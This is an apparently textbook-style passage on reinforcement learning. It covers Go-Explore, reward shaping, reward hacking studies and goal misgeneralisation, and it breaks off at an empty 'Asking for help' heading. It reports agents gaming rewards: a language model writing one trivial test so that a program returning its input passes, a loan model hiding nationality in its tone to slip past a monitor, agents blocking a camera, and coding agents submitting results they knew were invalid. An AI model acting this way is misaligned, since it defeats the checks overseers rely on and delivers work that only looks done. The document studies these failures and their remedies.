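*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests two reasons why agents with novelty bonuses get stuck. In *detachment*, an agent leaves an area before it has finished exploring it and doesn't find its way back, because it has already used up the bonus along the route. In *derailment*, the agent tries to return to a promising place, but its random exploratory actions take it off the route. If the route needs 100 exact actions and the agent gets each one wrong 5% of the time, it arrives in only 0.6% of attempts.

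Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places and the routes to them. It groups similar situations into *cells* and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those that seem promising, such as ones it has rarely visited.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
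4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one has a higher score or is equally good and shorter.

This search produces sequences of actions that work only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way. A second phase therefore trains a neural network on a version of the game with random disturbances. It uses Salimans and Chen's method of starting near the end of a recording, but the recordings come from the search instead of a person.

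A simulated robot arm tests Go-Explore more clearly than game scores do. In Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues' *First return, then explore* (2020), the arm has to put an object on a particular shelf and receives a reward only when it succeeds. Go-Explore quickly found solutions for all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus used the same cells and trained for 50 times as long but never found a reward. It couldn't learn to grasp the object reliably, which the paper attributes to derailment.

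### What counts as a new place

Go-Explore adds a situation to its archive only if it belongs to a new cell, so the designers' definition of a cell determines what the search can discover. Nothing would count as new if all screens shared one cell, while the archive would become too large to search if each screen had its own.

The 2019 paper compares two definitions of a cell. The first shrinks each screen to an 11 × 8 greyscale picture with only a few shades, and treats identical pictures as one cell. The second uses features that the researchers picked by hand. For Montezuma's Revenge, they used the character's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where the character found the keys it is carrying, so standing at a door with a key is a different cell from standing there without one. For Pitfall, they used only the position and the room.

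| Result of the search | Shrunken pictures | Hand-picked features |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms found in Montezuma's Revenge, all levels | 35 | 238 |
| Rooms found in Pitfall | 22 | 255 (all) |
| Best score in Pitfall | No reward found | 70,264 |

Pitfall has many places that look almost identical but require different actions, the same state aliasing as in the three-cell example. The room number distinguishes them. Using more shades of grey increased the number of rooms found to as many as 30, but then the program ran out of memory. The comparison is harder to interpret for Montezuma's Revenge, because the search with hand-picked features also favoured cells in the highest level reached so far.

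The features help only the search, since the final network still receives just pixels. The network failed to learn the full-length routes through Pitfall, possibly because it couldn't distinguish places that look alike. Training succeeded only after the routes were shortened.

The method in *First return, then explore* automatically adjusts the size and shading of the pictures during the search. With this change, shrunken pictures were enough to score 6,945 on Pitfall, slightly above the human average. Some later agents use a language model to judge which situations are worth exploring, so what counts as interesting depends on the model's training instead of a list of features.

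| Method | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | 3,439 | None |
| RND | 8,152 | None |
| Go-Explore, shrunken pictures | 43,791 | Restoring saved states |
| Go-Explore, learned return policy | 97,728 | Hand-picked features |
| Go-Explore, hand-picked features | 1,731,645 | Restoring saved states, hand-picked features |

The highest score beats the human record of 1.2 million, but the methods' scores aren't directly comparable. Pseudo-count and RND agents faced random disturbances throughout training, while Go-Explore's search could restore a saved state exactly. The version of Go-Explore that used a learned policy to play its way back to each cell also got good results, so they don't depend entirely on saved states.

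Restoring states can also mislead the search. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine an agent crossing a busy road. With enough exact repetitions, the search finds a lucky gap in the traffic and chooses it over the longer route across a bridge, although no policy could cross the road safely when the traffic varies. In Montezuma's Revenge, the search found a little-known bug that keeps the character in a treasure room where valuable gems keep appearing. With shrunken pictures, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level, and the best route in 51 of those 57 used the bug. The researchers removed these routes before training the network.

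### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers who know roughly where the goal is can reward progress towards it, which is called *reward shaping*. The agent may then learn to collect the bonus instead of reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met this problem when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They gave it a bonus for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

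A straight path shows why. Suppose the goal is five steps away, reaching it earns 1 and ends the task, and every step towards it earns a bonus of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight to the goal has a return of 4.75. Stepping forward and back forever earns the bonus on every second step, for a return of

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} = 5.26$$

The agent therefore does better by never arriving.

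Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each step along the path towards the goal, the first step forward earns a bonus of $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$ and the step back earns $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$. The second bonus arrives a step later, so it is discounted by 0.9, and the bonuses for the round trip total $0.9 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0$.

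The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a run of $T$ steps, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If the run can end, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the bonuses total $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

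Novelty bonuses don't cancel in this way, so they can change what the agent does. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such dangerous moments stay novel because the agent rarely manages to reach them.

Shaping can also make learning much easier. Suppose the potential of each state equals its optimal value, the return from acting as well as possible from there. The best action's immediate reward plus its expected bonus is then zero, and the total for any worse action is negative, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, but a rough estimate may still help.

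### Which rewards agents learn fastest

Keeping the best policy unchanged doesn't guarantee fast learning, since a potential can also steer the agent away from the goal. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) treats preserving the best policy (invariance) as one of three aims, along with making the reward interpretable and informative enough to speed up learning.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about 10 million random reward functions for Russell and Norvig's grid. Only 5,000 made the intended policy optimal, and Q-learning learned it much faster with some of these than with others. Learning was generally faster when the reward would still favour the intended policy with a smaller discount factor, so the agent didn't need to look as far ahead. Sowerby and colleagues also recommend a large *action gap*, the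 difference in value between the best action and the next best.

One experiment compared several rewards on a row of 60 states with the goal at one end. With a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the action gap was about 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal, it was about 0.0485, and the agent learned faster. Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons had earlier explained why the penalty helps. If every action's value starts at zero, the agent gets no guidance from a goal reward until it reaches the goal by chance, which can take exponentially long. A penalty makes the actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones.

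These two rewards differ only in shaping and scale. Suppose the potential is 1 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, each ordinary step earns $0.95 - 1 = -0.05$, and the step into the goal earns $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. Multiplying these rewards by 20 gives the step penalty, which also explains why the action gap is about 20 times larger. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but the time an agent needs to find it can differ greatly.

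Adding rewards along the way didn't always help. When Sowerby and colleagues gave the same small advantage to every third state, the agent learned more slowly than with only a step penalty and a goal reward. It learned much faster with subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal. It could also learn quickly when every state had a different reward, but it did far worse with a reward of this kind whose action gap was close to zero. These experiments used small environments and mostly Q-learning, so they don't establish how large the differences would be in a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

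## A traffic simulator: reward hacking as limits are loosened

Agents in Montezuma's Revenge scored badly because they didn't find the behaviour that earned the most points. When the reward is faulty, designers may be better off if agents don't find that behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards. They then gave the agents larger networks, longer training, finer controls or better observations, and measured whether the results got worse.

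### The car that stayed on the ramp

One of their environments is a traffic simulator in which cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of the remaining cars. It observes the position and velocity of each car it controls, and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designers want short commutes, but they reward the agent for the mean velocity of all the cars.

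Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, so the cars on the highway didn't have to brake. Because those cars greatly outnumbered the ones on the ramp, the mean velocity rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

Some invented numbers make the incentive clear. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, the ten travel at 27 metres per second and the newcomer at 25. If it stops, the ten travel at 30. The mean velocities are

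$$\frac{10 \times 27 + 25}{11} = 26.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 \times 30 + 0}{11} = 27.3$$

so stopping earns more. With $n$ cars on the highway, stopping adds $3n$ to the total velocity and subtracts 25, so it pays off once there are nine or more. Commute times rank the two policies the other way round. On a journey of 2,700 metres, the eleven cars take 101 seconds on average if the last one merges. If it waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the average is at least 136 seconds, although the other ten cars each save 10 seconds. Stopping a car can cost the total no more than that car's velocity, but there is no limit to how long its passengers wait.

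This is reward hacking, caused by a flawed reward. In the next case, CoinRun, agents learn the wrong goal even though the reward is correct.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used three other environments. In a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules, which have five levels. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river.

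They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments and judged the agents by a *true reward* that was not used in training. Some proxies include the right considerations but weight them wrongly. Others measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing in too small an area.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
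| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses mean velocity instead of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Area | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | Weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
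| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses medical risk instead of cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. The true reward fell with only one of the four wrongly weighted proxies, compared with four of the other five. This suggests that wrong weights are less harmful than the other faults, though nine cases are too few to establish it.

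Two of the five cases are much less clear failures than the car on the ramp, because they depend on whose aim counts as the true one. In the epidemic, the larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules can cause unrest when few people are visibly ill, but a health official might call it good policy. In the diabetes case, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, extra insulin saves money only if it takes no more than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit. The larger network's treatment cost more overall.

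A wrong measure can be harmless, as it was in the game Riverraid. Agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully as their networks grew. They survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which are worth points, so their game scores rose as well. However, some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the clock runs, which let them survive without shooting.

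### Loosening one limit at a time

Pan and colleagues describe all these changes as increases in *optimisation power*, which they define as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". Optimisation power depends on network size, training steps, actions and observations. The definition therefore covers both the behaviours available to the agent and those it finds, and a larger network can add to either. The reward function stays the same, so as optimisation power increases, the agent comes closer to the behaviour that earns the most reward.

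*Network size.* The researchers varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in the five cases above they earned less true reward. Network size is the only change the researchers tried with all nine proxies.

*Training steps.* In Riverraid, with the proxy that undervalues smooth movement, both rewards rose at first. With further training, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Larger networks had done no harm with this proxy, so an experiment that varied only network size would not have revealed the fault.

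*Finer actions.* The traffic simulator rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a choice of 0.4 becomes 0, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it stays 0.4. As $\varepsilon$ got smaller, the true reward fell, but the proxy reward stayed roughly the same.

*Better observations.* In the epidemic simulation, random testing covered more of the population, so the agent had more information about how far the infection had spread. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

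The last two results don't quite fit the idea of an agent that gives up true reward to gain proxy reward, because the proxy reward hardly changed. Perhaps several policies score about equally well on the proxy, and finer control or better information changes which one the agent learns. The training signal would then not favour the policy that people prefer.

### How a weak agent hides a faulty reward

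Suppose an early version of the car on the ramp can't stop. With the invented numbers above, it merges, commutes are short, and a tester has no reason to suspect the reward. An engineer then adds a brake and retrains the car. The reward function hasn't changed, but the car can now earn more reward by blocking the ramp than by merging. A poor sensor can also hide a fault in the reward, because an agent that can't detect an outbreak early can't impose early restrictions.

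The multiples of 0.1 include all the whole numbers, so every policy available with the coarse control is still available with the fine one. The highest possible proxy return can therefore only stay the same or rise, but the true return of the policy that achieves it can rise or fall. Designers who follow Kanervisto and colleagues' advice to restore removed actions later should test the reward again after each addition, and after any switch to a better camera or larger network, even if the reward itself hasn't changed.

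The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Pan and colleagues tested finer actions, better observations and longer training in only one environment each. They also chose the nine proxies because they were faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The evidence for sudden changes comes from small samples too. Pan and colleagues collected between 10 and 23 policies for each of the traffic and epidemic cases, and scored each traffic policy on only five runs. A drop between two neighbouring network sizes can look more abrupt than it is. But at least the change between merging and refusing to merge isn't an artefact of the plot, because these are different behaviours.

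If such changes are sudden, watching a trend won't give much warning of them. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a small network that people had checked and accepted. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck and 45.2% on the epidemic. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one case.

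### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe however capable the agent becomes. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

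Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen can give two outcomes the same score when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

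That safety disappears if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and kitchen, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. Another always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom 10% of the time, so its proxy and true returns are both 1.1. The second policy has the higher proxy return, even though the owner prefers the first.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all equally. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the proxy's direction matches the true reward's, some small change in the frequencies raises the proxy return and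 lowers the true one, and an agent that can vary its policy in every direction can make that change. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because these policies can still vary a little in every direction.

If the set of policies is finite, the harmful change may not lead to any policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has a useful-looking proxy that is unhackable, even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy when designers can't write down the true reward. They conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or the optimisation, or else avoid reward maximisation.

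They acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no agent would ever find that pair. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, and they point out that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Four of the nine proxies in Pan and colleagues' study were probably hackable in this sense, but did no harm as the networks grew.

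*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a looser definition of reward hacking. The proxy and true reward need only tend to rise and fall together in the situations that a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, encounters. Hacking occurs if training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Mean velocity meets the first condition because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when everyone drives normally, but it no longer reliably indicates shorter commutes once a car parks on the ramp.

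This suggests keeping the agent close to the base policy. A KL penalty, like the one that preserved the Minecraft agent's imitated skills, compares the policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there, because a small change in action can lead to very different situations. They found hacking in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes environments, which they reran, and in chatbot training, which they added. Their penalty improved the true reward in all four, while a penalty on action probabilities was hard to tune in some.

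### Shortening the horizon

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that distance from a base policy has no direct connection with danger. They also doubt that designers can simply remove risky actions from a general-purpose agent, because there are usually many ways to reach the same outcome. Their method limits how far into the future rewards count during training.

They target *multi-step* reward hacks, in which at least two steps are needed and neither is enough alone. Ordinary training rewards an early step for everything that follows, so an agent can learn to prepare a hack. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on

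$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. If the approval equals the best return obtainable after the action, looking one step ahead is enough to act optimally, for the same reason as with a perfect potential in reward shaping.

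Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- *Writing code and its tests.* A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. It earns reward for correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem, and for a program that passes them. With ordinary training, it learned to repeat one trivial test. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
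- *Loan applications.* The model summarises an application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone, which the monitor missed, and used the tone to reject them. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.
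- *Camera Dropbox.* In a 4 × 4 grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice.

The researchers varied the agents' horizon in the grid. With accurate approval, agents with a short horizon pushed in one box, and agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they still succeeded without hacking over a range of horizons. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) uses the released data for neural-network agents to calculate a final hacking rate of 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA.

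The result depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model in the loan task, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with trained classifiers. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so the agents may not have learned much yet.

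Limiting the horizon also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring. MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

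### Reward hacking in coding models

Coding models have many opportunities for hacks of this kind. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that their training and evaluation rely mostly on hidden tests, and passing the tests counts as solving the problem. It reports that on hard problems, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Training on rewards that a model can hack may also teach it to misbehave in other ways, which a later case covers.

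*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models cheat on tasks that they can't pass honestly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a set of these tasks in which one expected value in the visible tests is wrong. A correct program fails that test, so a model whose program passes every visible test must have cheated. *ImpossibleBench* found that leading models cheated often and that stronger models generally cheated more, as Pan and colleagues' results would suggest.

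Other tests don't show the same trend. *EvilGenie* (2025) found hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined, and far more of it when the problem was ambiguous. But among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while GPT-4o solved 79.5% and used one in 0.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. A more capable model can find more hacks, but its developers may also have trained it not to use them. Pan and colleagues' agents had no such training, so their results are better evidence of what a faulty reward makes possible than of what a particular product will do.

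Rates of reward hacking also depend heavily on the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to involve reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played a series of text games that contained a hack, and each model could see its earlier games. Two of the models never hacked in this setting. The other three often played several games before they discovered the hack, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

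## CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

The car that parked on the ramp had a faulty reward, but agents can also go wrong with a correct one. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want and always puts the coin at the far right.

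### What happened when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points, and reaching it ended the level. The agents observed only the current screen and learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in small updates.

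The trained agents reliably reached the coin in ordinary levels. When the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place in new levels, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and jumping over obstacles. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, after training in which the right and wrong goals led to the same behaviour.

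Langosco and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent reached the end without the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so they also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than that, but still far too often for agents meant to seek it.

A success rate alone would have hidden much of the problem by suggesting partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

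Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

### Two rewards with the same training signal

Compare the designers' reward with another that gives 10 points for reaching the end of the level. At any moment, the agent is in one of four situations:

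| Situation | Occurs in training? | Reward for the coin | Reward for reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at the coin, not at the end | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| At the coin, at the end | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| At the coin, not at the end | Never | 10 | 0 |
| Not at the coin, at the end | Never | 0 | 10 |

The two rewards differ only in the last two rows. In the original training levels they are equal at every step, so every policy has the same return under both. If the designers swapped one reward for the other and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers, training would produce the same network. Training for longer on these levels can't help, because going to the coin and going to the end of the level earn the same reward.

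The 100,000 levels differed in their terrain and obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place. The agent could learn either to seek the coin or to run right, and both policies earn the same reward on these levels. Two different rewards therefore fit the same set of levels, whereas in the earlier grid world, one task could need different rewards in different environments. The coin is visible on the screen, so the observations aren't the cause either.

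### Which goal the agent learns

When the reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, the outcome depends on the network, the learning algorithm and chance. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, either because its features are simpler or because it provides more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, running right is simpler than finding a small coin.

Their keys-and-chests game illustrates the role of frequent feedback. An agent collects keys in a maze and uses each one to open a chest, but it earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the key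 icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

In two other experiments, a mouse searched a maze. In the first, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Placing the cheese anywhere in a larger region during training helped, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In the second, the mouse trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

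Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the images shown to the agents made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. When they removed this difference in a simpler maze, most agents still preferred the yellow gem.

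The agents receive each picture as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent that learns to find the yellow line in the red grid can't detect a green line there, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both colours. When the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random starting conditions, some preferred the green line and others the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape comes largely from an arbitrary choice of grid, although this doesn't explain every agent's behaviour.

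Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, so neither preference is a general rule. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in two stages, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent. They scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and in 89.73% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

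Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model that gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training raises the total for the goal object to a fixed level. Suppose this level is 1, all values start at 0, and training divides each increase equally between the object's colour and shape:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
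|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

Red already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage starts, so the diamond shape gains little. The agent ends up preferring the red cross, although it trained on the red diamond last. The full model also allows some features to be more noticeable than others. It predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted their choices nearly as well, so order seems to have a fairly small effect overall.

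### Neither incompetence nor a faulty reward

An agent that fails in a new situation may have lost its skills, or it may be using them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates both kinds of failure with one agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It trained alongside a bot that visited them in the correct order, and learned to follow the bot.

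When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck. When they replaced the bot with one that chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included its past rewards.

Making an agent more capable may therefore not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a better model of its environment should make fewer mistakes from incompetence, but may also pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

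Unlike the parked car, the CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward when the coin is in a different place. A developer can therefore detect goal misgeneralisation by measuring the reward in suitable new levels, but the same test wouldn't reveal the fault in the traffic simulator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both problems at once.

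### Varying the training levels

The most direct remedy is to include the missing situations in training, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in 2% of levels. This works if the designers know what to vary, but they would have no reason to move the coin unless they suspected the agent might be learning to run to the right.

Sometimes the agent's own behaviour creates the new situation. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, agents collect apples for a reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. When they played games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Training on games of 100 steps solved the problem because those games included periods without monsters.

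In another grid world, an agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilful, it usually cut down all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Designers can't easily list every situation of this kind in advance, and opponents can also lead a game-playing agent into positions that didn't occur in its training.

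### Letting the training program choose the levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require designers to know which wrong goal an agent might learn. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce a mouse with the wrong goal.

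*Regret* is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and 1 in mazes where going to the corner fails. *Minimax regret* training aims to produce the policy with the smallest regret on its worst levels. A second part of the program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels with high regret, so the mouse soon trains mostly on mazes where going to the corner fails.

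Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy observes the full level and its worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mix of the available levels. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this when levels that separate the two goals are rare.

They compared the methods in three grid worlds. With ordinary random sampling, agents in two of them learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods generally learned the intended goal with smaller shares of these levels. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and calculate the best possible return exactly, worked well at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

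That exact calculation usually isn't possible outside simple games. In keys and chests, the same method did worse than random sampling when it estimated the best return from the agent's past scores. High scores were hard to get by chance in levels with few chests, so past scores gave little evidence of how much better the agent could do there.

The level generator has to be able to produce levels that expose a mistaken goal, but the designers don't have to know which mistaken goal the agent might learn. When the training set contained no such levels, the method succeeded only if the program's edits could create them. The reward also has to be correct in those rare levels, which the designers may never have thought about.

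### Asking for help

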